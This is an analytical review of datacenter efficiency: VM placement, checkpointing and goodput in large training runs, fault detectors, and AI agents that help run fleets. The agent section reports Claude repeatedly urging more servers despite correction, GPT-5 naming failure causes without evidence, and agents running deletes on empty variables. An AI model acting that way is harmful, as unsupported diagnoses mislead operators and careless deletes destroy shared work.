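In the first three pilots, both halves of the pool faced the same changes in demand, and the differences were statistically significant. The last two pilots had no hosts without NILAS for comparison. For the fourth, Google used a statistical method to forecast from earlier data what would have happened without NILAS. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals. After the pilots, Google introduced NILAS across its fleet for one VM family and found that the share of empty hosts in that family rose by 4 percentage points.

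### How much stranded capacity came back

Ling and colleagues also report that NILAS reduced stranded processor capacity by about 3% and stranded memory by about 2%. Both figures come from a single pool, the fourth in the table, because Google can measure stranding accurately only for a whole pool. The confidence intervals are wide, at 0.5–5.5% for processors and 0.2–3.8% for memory.

The researchers don't state whether these are percentage points or relative reductions, and the difference is large. If 10% of a pool's processor capacity is stranded, a cut of 3 percentage points makes another 3% of the pool's capacity usable, while a relative cut of 3% makes only 0.3% usable.

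The stranding figures seem more likely to be percentage points than relative reductions. Just before giving them, the researchers explain that each point of reduction equals 1% of capacity, and in the same passage they write the 4.9-point gain in empty hosts as "4.9%". But their abstract uses "pp" for empty hosts and a percent sign for stranding, so the stranding figures could be relative.

### What an empty host is worth

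Google can use empty hosts for large VMs and software updates, switch them to a low-power mode, or move them to a pool that needs more machines. Worah and Maas write that a 1-percentage-point increase in empty hosts is typically equivalent to saving 1% of a cluster's capacity.

That equivalence depends on how Google uses the hosts. Suppose ten hosts have 64 cores each, and VMs occupy 48 cores on every one. Then 160 cores are free, but no host is empty. If the scheduler had packed the same VMs tightly, they would fill seven and a half hosts and leave two empty. Google could then accept two 64-core VMs that wouldn't have fit before. But if customers want only 4-core VMs, the better packing adds no capacity, because 40 of them fit either way.

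An empty host therefore adds capacity when it runs a large VM that would otherwise have had to wait, or when it moves to a pool that is short of machines. It adds no capacity while it sits idle, and putting it in low-power mode saves electricity but allows more computing only if other machines can use that power. If Google keeps it for maintenance, updates finish sooner, and customers' VMs may need to move less often.

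The gains in empty hosts and stranding also overlap, because an empty host has room for many of the simulated VMs that Google uses to measure stranding. Adding the fourth pool's 4.9-point gain in empty hosts to its 3% reduction in stranded processor capacity would count some of the same capacity twice.

### Comparison with the 0.7% figure

The evidence that NILAS works is stronger than the evidence for AlphaEvolve's 0.7%, which is a single average with no published method or margin of error. For NILAS, Google explained its method and published separate results for pilots in five pools, all of which showed a gain. Three of the pilots had control groups, and Google ran the other two on whole pools partly to check that splitting a pool hadn't distorted the results.

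The size of the gain is less certain. The largest increase in the pilots was four times the smallest, and Google doesn't explain why the pools differed so much or how it chose them. Google gives no margin of error for the 4-point increase after the rollout, which covers only one VM family. That figure measures empty hosts, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.7%, which measures capacity that would otherwise be stranded. Google hasn't published an estimate of how much computing NILAS recovers across its whole fleet.

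## Operating records from large training runs

Better packing adds computing only if another job takes the freed space. A large training run already has its accelerators, but it loses computing time whenever something breaks. Since 2023, several companies that train large models have published figures for this loss. Some also use learned models to find faulty machines sooner.

### Why one fault stops thousands of accelerators

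In each training step, every accelerator processes its own share of the data or runs its own part of the model. The accelerators then exchange results and combine them into one update to the model's parameters. None can start the next step until the exchange ends, so if one fails, the others wait for a result that never arrives. In the simplest systems, the whole job then restarts from its last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model's state, and repeats every step completed since.

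A slow machine can slow a whole training run without stopping it. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Amazon in which a GPU's network adapter failed and the software rerouted its traffic through another GPU's adapter without raising an alarm. Each step then took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4, which slowed the whole job by about 3.5%.

Larger runs stop more often because they have more parts that can fail. If faults are independent:

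time between faults in the run = average time between faults per accelerator ÷ number of accelerators

Meta's Llama 3 run used up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. That is one fault per GPU every 5.8 years, including faults in the networks, software and other equipment the GPUs depend on. At the same rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate for network links alone. Even if each link lasted five years on average, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first failure within half an hour.

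*TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job and 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 training run. The Llama 3 run used about 16 times as many GPUs but failed only about three times as often, so differences in hardware, software and maintenance must also affect how often runs fail.

### How often to save

A run that saves checkpoints too often spends too much time saving, and one that saves too rarely repeats too much work after a fault. Suppose that each save pauses training for a time d, faults come every M on average, and the run saves at intervals of T. Saving then takes about d/T of the time. A fault comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it costs T/2 of repeated work:

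share of time lost ≈ d/T + T/(2M)

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal:

best interval: T = √(2dM)

smallest loss = √(2d/M)

If a save takes 1 minute and faults come every 3 hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. The run then loses 5.3% of its time to saving and another 5.3% to repeating work lost in faults, about 10.5% in total. If diagnosis and restarting take 10 minutes per fault, the run loses another 5.6%.

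The loss is proportional to the square root of the save time, so saving four times as fast only halves it. Cutting each save from 1 minute to 1 second would still reduce the loss to 1.4%, with a best interval of about two and a half minutes.

Companies have found ways to save a model's state quickly during training. Google's *Gemini* (2023) describes keeping extra copies of the state in the memory of the training machines, so that a run can recover from an intact copy instead of reading one from storage. ByteDance's ByteRobust system copies the state into ordinary memory while the GPUs keep computing, and also sends a copy to another machine. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 16,384 GPUs in which ByteRobust paused training for 0.02 seconds per save, compared with 13 seconds for a standard method. ByteDance could therefore save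 after every step and lose less than 1% of its training speed.

### What companies have reported

Meta described its more recent runs in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, February 2026). The newest record is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) by the AI company Reflection. The table also includes Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

| Source | Run | Share of time | What the share counts |
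|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini* | Largest run, on TPUs | 97%, up from 85% | Computing useful new steps |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Up to 16,384 GPUs | Over 90% | Useful training |
| *Gemini 2.5* | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93.4% | All computation, including repeated steps |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 GPUs for three months | Up to 97% | Productive training |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% | Effective training |
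| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days | 77.0% | Steps kept in the final model |

These percentages aren't fully comparable. Google's 93.4% for Gemini 2.5 covers all the time its TPUs spent computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or rollbacks made while debugging the model, so only about 89% of the time went to progress that Google kept. That is lower than the 97% from 2023, but hardware failures interrupted the newer run several times an hour.

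With three interruptions an hour and a ten-minute stop for each, a conventional system would have left the run idle half the time. Google's software drops the failed group of chips and continues with the rest at about 97% of normal speed. The run loses only tens of seconds per interruption.

Meta uses a similar method for runs on about 100,000 GPUs. It divides them into groups of several thousand, each training the whole model on part of the data. If a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and that group copies the current state from the others when it rejoins. In tests on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause after a fault from 10 minutes to 3. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that it would raise effective training time from 44% to 80% if faults came every 18 minutes.

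The benefit depends heavily on that fault rate. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, a 100,000-GPU job would be interrupted every 50 minutes. If each interruption stopped the job for ten minutes, it would already be running 80% of the time.

Some stops are deliberate. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted more than 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs, and 17% of the incidents were restarts to change code or data. ByteDance shortened these restarts by keeping the machines while changing the code. On 16,384 GPUs, this took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds to put the job back in the queue.

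### Where Reflection's time went

Reflection's unusually detailed record shows that its run recovered from interruptions 103 times, with a median recovery time of 9.7 minutes. At that length, 103 recoveries would have taken about 17 hours. But 23% of 21.9 days is about 5 days. The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, which leaves 3.3 days, nearly five times as long as the 17 hours. The time beyond those 17 hours must have gone to repeated steps and a smaller number of long outages.

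Goodput also leaves out some of the lost work, because it counts slow steps in full. After a restart, the run took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. The GPUs reached 21% of their theoretical maximum speed in steady operation, but averaged 18% once Reflection included these slow periods. Together, the 77.0% goodput and the slow restarts mean that the run did about 66% of the work that the same GPUs could have done in 21.9 days of steady operation.

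Near the end, Reflection relaunched the run with several fixes, including new alert thresholds, a different checkpoint frequency and better hardware checks. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. The final stretch lasted only 3.4 days, so luck may explain some of the improvement, but most of the earlier loss was probably avoidable.

### Learned detection of faulty machines

Before a stopped job can safely restart, someone has to find the machine that caused the problem. At ByteDance in 2023, manual diagnosis took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days. Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Minder*, describe a learned detector that had been running there for over a year. It relies on the fact that machines in a well-balanced training job behave alike, so a faulty one should stand out. About every eight minutes, it repeats these steps:

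1. Minder collects the last 15 minutes of readings from every machine, such as processor use, GPU activity and signs of network congestion.
2. It picks the kind of reading most sensitive to faults. A small neural network, trained mostly on normal readings, compresses and reconstructs short stretches of each machine's data, which removes noise.
3. It calculates how much each machine's result differs from all the others and marks the most unusual machine as a suspect if the difference is large enough.
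4. If the same machine stays the suspect for about four minutes, Minder raises an alert. If not, it tries the next kind of reading.

The cluster's software then replaces the machine, and the job restarts from a recent checkpoint.

Deng and colleagues tested Minder on real faults from nine months of operation, using the first three months for training. Its *precision*, the share of its alerts that were correct, was 90.4%. Its *recall*, the share of faults for which it found the right machine, was 88.3%. The test included only faults whose cause engineers had confirmed, so it may have left out some of the hardest ones.

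Each Minder check takes 3.6 seconds on average, which Deng and colleagues describe as 500 times faster than manual diagnosis. But the abnormal behavior must last about four minutes, and the next check may be up to eight minutes away, so detection could take about 12 minutes. Even then, Minder would save 18 minutes compared with a half-hour manual search. At ByteDance's average of two faults a day, it would save 36 minutes a day, or 2.5% of the run's time, if the job would otherwise have been stopped for all of that time. Minder may save more when symptoms appear before the job stops.

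Comparing machines with one another was enough to find most faults, even without Minder's neural network. When Deng and colleagues replaced the network with a standard statistical measure of how unusual each machine was, precision and recall each fell by about 12 percentage points, to 78.8% and 76.7%.

### Detection without learned models

Other companies get good results from fixed rules. When a job at Meta hangs, a program works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the one holding them up. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs, and the program identified the right server in 97.8% of them. The program takes less than five seconds even for jobs with 32,000 GPUs. This result doesn't show that the program is better than Minder, because artificial faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

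Amazon's Guard looks for machines that are slow rather than broken. Heat is a common cause. In one example, a GPU at 77°C ran at 1.38 gigahertz, while one at 50°C ran at 1.93. Guard compares each machine's temperature, clock speed, power use and network performance with those of others in the same job. If several readings stay abnormal, Amazon schedules a one- to two-hour test of the machine.

Guard wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy samples and missed 7.8% of faulty ones, which is why Amazon checks machines before replacing them. Jobs ran for an average of 6.6 hours between failures with basic hardware tests alone, and 16.7 hours with Guard's monitoring and its most thorough tests. The GPUs' average speed rose from 5% to 17% of their theoretical maximum. A well-run cluster would probably gain less, because 5% is a very low starting point.

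ByteDance also saves time by not searching for the exact faulty machine. When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares what each machine's programs are doing, treats the most common pattern as healthy, and removes the whole group of machines that contains the exceptions. In a 9,600-GPU job, this typically removes six or seven healthy machines along with one or two faulty ones. Losing those healthy machines wastes little compared with leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a longer search.

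### Predicting failures before they happen

*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Falcon, another ByteDance system, which is meant to identify GPUs that are about to fail. Its models, most of them collections of decision trees, use temperature, power, memory errors and other readings. They also compare each GPU with others doing the same task on the same machine, because a heavy workload should affect all of them alike. Each model estimates the chance of one type of fault in the next six hours, and Falcon issues a warning only if the risk stays high.

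In tests on past data, Falcon caught 33–80% of faults, depending on the type, and 22–67% of its warnings were correct. The median warning came 17–36 hours before engineers recorded the fault.

ByteDance then used a more cautious version of Falcon for one type of fault, in which a GPU can't replace damaged rows of its memory. In one month on more than 10,000 GPUs, it raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them. This is good evidence that the alerts are reliable, but ByteDance keeps the total number of such faults confidential, so outsiders can't tell what share Falcon caught. Sun and colleagues don't estimate how much training time Falcon saved. In principle, a correct warning lets operators save a checkpoint and move the work before the GPU fails, which avoids repeating training steps and an emergency search for the fault.

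### Silent calculation errors

A faulty chip can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which is called *silent data corruption*. The error then spreads to every other machine when they exchange results. Google expected this to affect training of its first Gemini models every week or two. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, such errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to huge values.

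The main defense is to repeat a calculation and see whether the answer changes. Google's software repeats any step that has suspicious results, then compares intermediate values from each chip to find the faulty one. During the Gemini 2.5 run, it repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware errors, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. Google now finds the faulty chip within minutes, whereas on earlier runs it could take many hours.

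ByteDance can identify a faulty machine with two rounds of tests. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. Engineers first divide them into six groups of four consecutive machines and run a smaller version of the job on each group. If the group with machines 12–15 fails, they regroup all 24 by each number's remainder after division by six and repeat the test. If the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 then fails, the faulty machine must be 13, the only one in both failing groups. This works only if the error appears in both rounds, and intermittent errors may not.

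These methods repeat calculations under controlled conditions and don't need a learned model. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) propose flagging potentially harmful updates to the model and recomputing the training step. This worked in experiments on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than the models in the company records.

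### How much of the gain comes from AI

Most of the documented improvements come from ordinary engineering. Google credits faster recovery from copies in memory for its increase from 85% to 97%. Across 19 large ByteDance jobs, removing machines that failed simple checks resolved 33% of failures, retrying resolved 23%, and undoing recent code changes resolved 9%. Only about 1% of failures needed the two rounds of group tests.

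Spare machines also help, but goodput doesn't include the capacity held in reserve. ByteDance keeps four spares for a job on 1,024 machines, or about 0.4%. Google Cloud plans for 130 of the 144 blocks in a large group of its Ironwood TPUs to be available together for 95% of the month. A training run sized for 130 blocks leaves out almost 10% of the group, although smaller jobs could use some of the rest.

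None of the records in the table isolates the contribution of learned models. Reflection's figures allow a rough estimate of the time that better detection could save. Detecting a fault, shutting down the job and finding replacement machines took a median of 5.5 minutes. Over 103 recoveries, that comes to about 9.4 hours, or 2% of the time the cluster was available for the run. Even an instant, perfect detector would have recovered at most about 2% from typical restarts. It could have saved more by shortening long outages or finding slow machines, because goodput doesn't count the time lost to slow machines.

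### Recovered time as training compute

Time recovered in a training run is training compute from the start, because the accelerators already belong to the run. The company doesn't have to decide how to divide it between training and other uses, as it does with capacity recovered elsewhere in its fleet. If chip speed stays the same:

extra training = (new goodput ÷ old goodput) − 1

Raising goodput from 90% to 92% yields 2.2% more training, the same as adding 2,200 accelerators to a run that has 100,000. If the company doesn't need more training steps, the run ends sooner and frees the accelerators for the next job. By the same calculation, Google's improvement from 85% to 97% yielded 14% more training. A run already at 97% could gain at most another 3.1%, whether from AI or from ordinary engineering.

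## Company reports of AI agents that tune and run fleets

Systems such as Minder, NILAS and Google's cooling software each make one kind of decision from a fixed set of inputs. Minder can pick out a faulty machine, but it can't check for recent software changes or write a fix. An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly uses a tool, such as a database query or a code search, reads the result and decides what to do next. Engineers investigate problems in much the same way, and in 2026 several companies described giving agents some of this work. Most of their accounts are product announcements, blog posts or talks, with few measurements.

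### Meta's search for wasteful code

Utilization figures don't capture waste from unnecessary work, because a processor doing that work still counts as busy. According to Zewe (2026), in *Using AI to mitigate the growing environmental threat of data centers*, MIT computer scientist Christina Delimitrou sees "a lot of bloating" in data-center software and thinks removing it would reduce the need for new data centers.

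In April 2026, Meta described the agents it had added to its Capacity Efficiency program, which has worked on this problem for years. The program looks for ways to improve existing code, which Meta calls offense. It also looks for *regressions*, changes that make software use more resources, which Meta calls defense.

Detection software called FBDetect catches thousands of regressions a week, some as small as 0.005%. For a service whose servers draw 100 megawatts, a regression of that size wastes 5 kilowatts, and a thousand of them would waste 5 megawatts if nobody fixed them. Before the language model is used, FBDetect looks for the cause, mainly with older methods such as matching the functions that slowed down with recent code changes.

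Meta gives its agents tools and skills. Each *tool* does one thing, such as searching code, looking up past configurations or retrieving data on which functions use the most processor time. A *skill* is a set of written instructions that records how experienced engineers approach a type of problem. After FBDetect finds a regression and its likely cause, the agent takes three steps:

1. It looks up the functions that slowed down and the exact files and lines that the responsible change altered.
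2. It applies the skill for that codebase, language or type of regression. If a change made a program record too many events, for example, the skill may advise recording only a sample of them.
3. It writes a *pull request*, which is a proposed code change, and sends it to the engineer who made the original change for review.

Before this, Meta's engineers usually either reversed the original change, which slowed down product work, or ignored the regression and used more computing power than necessary. On offense, an engineer chooses a suggested improvement and asks the agent to write it. The agent reads the documentation and examples of similar fixes, writes the code and checks it. The engineer can then apply the code with one click.

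Meta reports that automation can cut a diagnosis from about 10 hours of manual work to about 30 minutes. This saves engineers' time, but the amount of computing it recovers depends on how long the problem would otherwise have lasted. If a regression wastes 5 kilowatts, fixing it 9.5 hours sooner saves about 48 kilowatt-hours, while fixing it a year sooner saves about 44,000 kilowatt-hours. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from problems that engineers would never have had time to fix. Meta doesn't report how many such problems the agents fix, or what share of the agents' pull requests engineers accept.

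Meta also makes the larger claim that the program has recovered "hundreds of megawatts". It credits the whole program for this and says only that the AI systems contribute to it. Meta gives no starting point or period for the total, which may include savings from before the agents existed. It also doesn't explain how it measures recovered power. Some of the total may be power that servers would have drawn if regressions had stayed in place, which Meta can estimate but not meter.

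### Google's measurements of similar changes

Google has published much better evidence for a related system. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes software that follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of choosing its own. Its developers first searched decades of Google's code changes for inefficient patterns that engineers had fixed. In one common pattern, a program adds items to a list without reserving enough space, so it repeatedly has to copy the list to a larger block of memory.

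ECO uses measurements from across the fleet to find functions that take a lot of processor time, then searches them for code that resembles a known pattern. A language model rewrites the code. Automatic tests and a second check by the model catch some errors, and an engineer reviews the changes that pass. After a change reaches production, Google's measurement system compares the resource use of different versions of the code, so engineers can estimate the effect of each change separately.

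Lin and colleagues report more than 6,400 completed changes, which together saved the equivalent of several hundred thousand "normalized" processor cores, presumably a standard unit that allows for differences between processors. If the total was 300,000, the average change saved about 47 cores. Google reversed fewer than 0.5% of the changes, or about 32 at most. The low rate is good evidence that the review process works, but a change that does no harm may still save little. Outsiders can't convert the total savings into a percentage of Google's fleet, so they can't compare them with the 0.7% from AlphaEvolve's placement rule.

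### AlphaEvolve's newer infrastructure results

Novikov and colleagues, in their May 2026 review, report three newer results that bear on operations. The clearest concerns Spanner, a Google database. Databases of this kind write new data in batches and later merge the batches into larger sorted files, so they write the same data to storage several times. *Write amplification* measures this repetition:

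write amplification = data written to storage ÷ data the user asked to write

AlphaEvolve improved the rules for merging and cut write amplification by 20%. If Spanner had been writing 10 gigabytes for each gigabyte of new data, it would now write 8. The storage devices could then handle more requests, and merging would probably take less processor time. The 20% figure doesn't measure gains in storage capacity or query speed.

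AlphaEvolve also suggested new strategies for *compilers*, the programs that turn source code into files a machine can run. These strategies reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%, a figure that apparently covers the program files but not the data they process. Smaller files may also let jobs start sooner, by just under 2 seconds if installation takes as long as it did at Google in 2015. The review doesn't indicate whether the programs also run faster.

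The third result concerns *caches*, which keep copies of data in fast memory in case a program needs them again. When a cache is full, a replacement policy determines what to remove. AlphaEvolve helped find more efficient policies in two days, compared with months for an earlier human effort. This comparison measures the speed of Google's research. The review gives no figure for how many more requests the new policies let the cache serve, which an outsider would need to estimate the capacity recovered. It mentions the policies next to its account of chip design, so they may be meant for future chips rather than the current fleet.

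### What OpenAI credits to its models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) makes one of the most direct claims that a leading model helps run its own infrastructure. OpenAI's researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug its training run, and engineers used it to find out why a cache was serving too few requests. During the launch, the model was also "dynamically scaling GPU clusters to adjust to traffic surges". OpenAI gives no figures for any of this and doesn't say whether the model could change the number of GPUs without approval, or whether it did better than ordinary software that adds machines when traffic rises.

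According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the company's software used to split the requests on each accelerator into a fixed number of chunks, to share the work among the chip's cores. A fixed number doesn't suit every mix of long and short requests. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, analyzed several weeks of traffic and wrote rules that divide the work more evenly, which increased the speed of token generation by over 20%. Ordinary software applies these rules, as it does AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg.

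OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving answers by 20%. The same budget would then pay for 25% more answers (1 ÷ 0.8). This gain came largely from rewriting *kernels*, the programs that run a model's calculations on a GPU. Separately, improving a small draft model, which proposes several tokens for the main model to check at once, increased token generation by more than 15%. Both changes mainly reduce the computing needed for each answer.

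The same announcement describes work closer to running a fleet. GPT-5.6 Sol looks for imbalances in live traffic, tests new ways of routing requests and keeps adjusting the routing rules. OpenAI writes that better load balancing "dramatically reduced" its costs, but doesn't say by how much. The model also started and monitored training runs for the draft model and intervened by itself when hardware failed. On a large run, that could save some of the time engineers spend on diagnosis. OpenAI doesn't report how many failures the model handled or how much training time it saved.

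### Agents that advise and agents that act

Many operators let agents investigate problems but not change anything. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reported in October that Aligned Data Centers was deploying Phaidra's Prism system across its sites. Prism reads data from power, cooling and other equipment, looks for early signs of trouble and answers operators' questions. It has read-only access, so operators have to make any changes it recommends themselves. Neither company has reported any performance figures.

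NVIDIA (2026) describes a similar approach on its own GPU clusters. Specialized agents investigate slow or failed jobs from different angles, such as hardware, networking and scheduling, and combine their findings. NVIDIA recommends read-only investigation to build trust, with engineers reviewing the evidence before they act.

Anthropic gives its agents more freedom in one narrow area. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer says Claude is the first to respond when the company's system for building and testing code fails. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It may advise engineers to take part of a cluster out of service or add machines, and it often proposes a code fix for them to review. A separate agent can act on its own when engineers release new software. It sends a small share of traffic to the new version, watches for problems, and raises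 or lowers that share.

Microsoft's agents may go further. QCon AI's *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for mid-December, describes agents that handle routine failures in Azure's GPU fleet. They choose from a closed list of actions and gain autonomy in stages. According to the summary, the human effort of running the fleet is now nearly constant, whereas a year earlier it grew with the number of clusters. The summary attributes this change to both the agents and new management software, and gives no figures.

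Closed lists matter because a convincing diagnosis can be wrong. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk from March 2026, Palcuie describes using Claude to keep Anthropic's service running. Claude searches records far faster than a person can. On New Year's Eve, it traced a burst of server errors to about 200 accounts, all sending exactly 22 images, and then to about 4,000 suspicious accounts created in the same period. Palcuie would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug.

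But Claude repeatedly misdiagnosed another kind of failure. Servers that run language models store intermediate results for text they have already processed. If they lose this cache, they have to process the text again, and the extra work looks like a jump in demand. Claude kept concluding that Anthropic needed more servers, although Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. An agent with permission to act on that diagnosis would have tied up more accelerators without fixing the fault. Palcuie said Claude could not take over from the engineers on call.

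Tests on simulated failures point to a related weakness. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) gave eleven language models tools to investigate failures in two sample applications. The best scores for identifying the cause were 78% on one application and 68% on the other. In about 30% of all cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. An engineer who has to approve a repair needs that evidence to know whether the diagnosis was a lucky guess. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones probably do better.

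Published research describes few AI agents that can change the systems they run. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys 22 systems that use language models to operate online services. Fourteen advised a person, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes. Both worked within tight restrictions, and nobody had compared their results with those of a control group in production. The survey excludes claims made only in marketing, so it could omit agents that companies say can make changes.

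### Missing comparisons

Zhao and colleagues say that showing an agent improves results requires a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harmful side effects. None of the 2026 accounts from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA describes such a comparison, even though engineers at these companies were also improving their systems in other ways.

Meta could run a proper test by randomly assigning half of the regressions that FBDetect finds to the agents and half to engineers working without them. It could then compare how much power each group of regressions wasted before they were fixed. With thousands of regressions a week, even a short test could give a clear answer.

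Selective reporting is another problem. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on its draft model, and OpenAI reports only the combined gain from the successful ones. Overfitting could have inflated that gain if engineers didn't check it on new workloads. ECO is the only code-changing system described here with a published rate of changes that engineers had to reverse. Several companies also have a commercial interest in the results, because they sell the models, chips or software that their agents use. Palcuie's talk is more persuasive because it describes failures of a product that Anthropic sells.

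### The load that agents add

Agents also use computing power, so the gain from using them is smaller than the capacity they recover:

net gain = capacity recovered − capacity the agents use

Lin and colleagues found that the cost of running ECO's language model was negligible compared with ECO's savings. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic don't report this cost for their agents. An agent's tests can use more computing power than its language model, especially if the agent runs hundreds of training experiments.

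*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on the load that agents create. It covers a Harvard research cluster with about 2,000 GPUs from July 7 to August 1, 2026. The agents there mostly wrote code and ran experiments for scientists, and didn't manage the cluster. The last column below is calculated from the shares.

| Measure | Share from users running agents | Amount per user, relative to other users |
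|---|---|---|
| Users | 19.5% | – |
| Jobs | 55.8% | 5.2 times |
| Processor core-hours | 29.1% | 1.7 times |
| GPU-hours | 42.7% | 3.1 times |

These figures don't show that agents caused all the extra use. Scientists with a lot of computing to do may be more likely to adopt agents, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups differ. Much of the extra computing may also have produced useful research.

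The agents' work habits show clearer signs of overhead. Agents canceled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people. About a third of their jobs finished within a minute, compared with 9% of people's, because agents often test an idea with a short job, then revise it and try again. They also asked the scheduler for updates 3.18 times per job, compared with 1.87 for people, sometimes by checking in a continuous loop. More jobs and more checks per job multiply the load on the scheduler.

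Shared storage is vulnerable too. Agents searched whole directory trees about eight times as often as people did. Each search sends many small requests to the storage system, so one agent exploring a large directory can slow the system down for everyone. An agent that investigates a fault by searching logs and code could have the same effect on a company's systems, possibly during an outage.

Agents also avoided some waste. When a job ran out of memory, they resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But an agent usually forgets what it learned when its session ends. Of the agent users who had failures, 57% had the same failure again on a separate occasion.

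Agents also sometimes used a command that deletes everything in a folder whose name is stored in a variable. Zheng and colleagues found that the variable was empty 3.5% of the time, which can make the command delete the wrong files. On a shared cluster, one such mistake could destroy other people's work and force them to use more computing time to redo it.

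## Whether recovered capacity reaches AI training

Most of the gains described so far come from equipment that doesn't train models. Google's placement rule recovers CPU and memory capacity in a fleet that also runs search, email and customers' virtual machines, and a better-run cooling plant benefits whatever computers are in the building. How much this helps AI training depends on how the company uses the recovered capacity.

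### Four routes to training

| Route | What it requires | Gains that could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in a training run get more done | Nothing more, because the run already has the machines | Finding faulty machines sooner; raising power limits where there is room |
| Freed general-purpose machines do work that supports training | Training that is short of CPU capacity, and free machines that it can use | AlphaEvolve's placement rule, lifetime predictions, ECO's code changes |
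| Freed power runs more accelerators | Chips to install, and the space, wiring and cooling for them | Cooling control, power oversubscription, removal of wasteful code |
| Avoided purchases pay for accelerators | A budget that can move to AI, and chips for sale | Any gain that lets a company buy less |

Any computing time recovered from experiments, the runs in which researchers test ideas, also goes back into experiments. Experiments probably have more time to recover than large training runs do. Denain and Wu (2026) write in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, that GPUs tend to be less busy during experiments than during final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

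Freed power isn't always where accelerators can use it. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing at Google, told Shah in *Q&A* (2026) that Google's latest AI systems are all liquid-cooled, so a room built for air-cooled servers may need new equipment before it can hold them. But power is available sooner at an existing site than at a new one, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

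Saved money is the most flexible route to AI training and the hardest to trace. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, or 121% of the cash its operations brought in. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that the company also raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares. A company in that position might use savings to borrow less instead of buying more accelerators.

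The company that recovers the capacity may not be the one that trains the model. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers from cloud providers, so if Microsoft packs Azure's virtual machines more tightly, Microsoft benefits first. Anthropic rents Google's TPUs, so if Google recovers capacity, it could be used to train a competitor's models.

A company that rents its machines can still make better use of them. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that Anthropic built to decide which work runs on which chips and in which cloud. Anthropic credits the software with keeping costs down but gives no figure for the saving.

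Such savings can be worth more than average prices suggest. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). About $5 billion of that was for short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable long-term ones. If Anthropic needed 1% less compute, it would save $99 million a quarter at the average price. But it would presumably drop short-term compute first. If that costs 50% more than long-term compute (an illustrative figure), the saving would be about $123 million.

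### Whether CPU savings are irrelevant to training

Large models train on accelerators, while AlphaEvolve's placement rule deals only with CPU and memory. The 0.7% it recovers could still contribute to AI progress if Lohmeyer's account of current AI work is right. He told Shah that with agents, "CPUs come to the forefront", because they coordinate agents, run the tools that agents call and handle "evaluation loops in reinforcement learning".

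Reinforcement learning for a coding model uses ordinary processors as well as accelerators. The accelerators generate many attempts at a programming task. The ordinary processors then set up an isolated environment for each attempt, run the code and its tests, and return a score, which the accelerators use to update the model. If the ordinary processors are too slow or too few, the expensive accelerators can sit idle.

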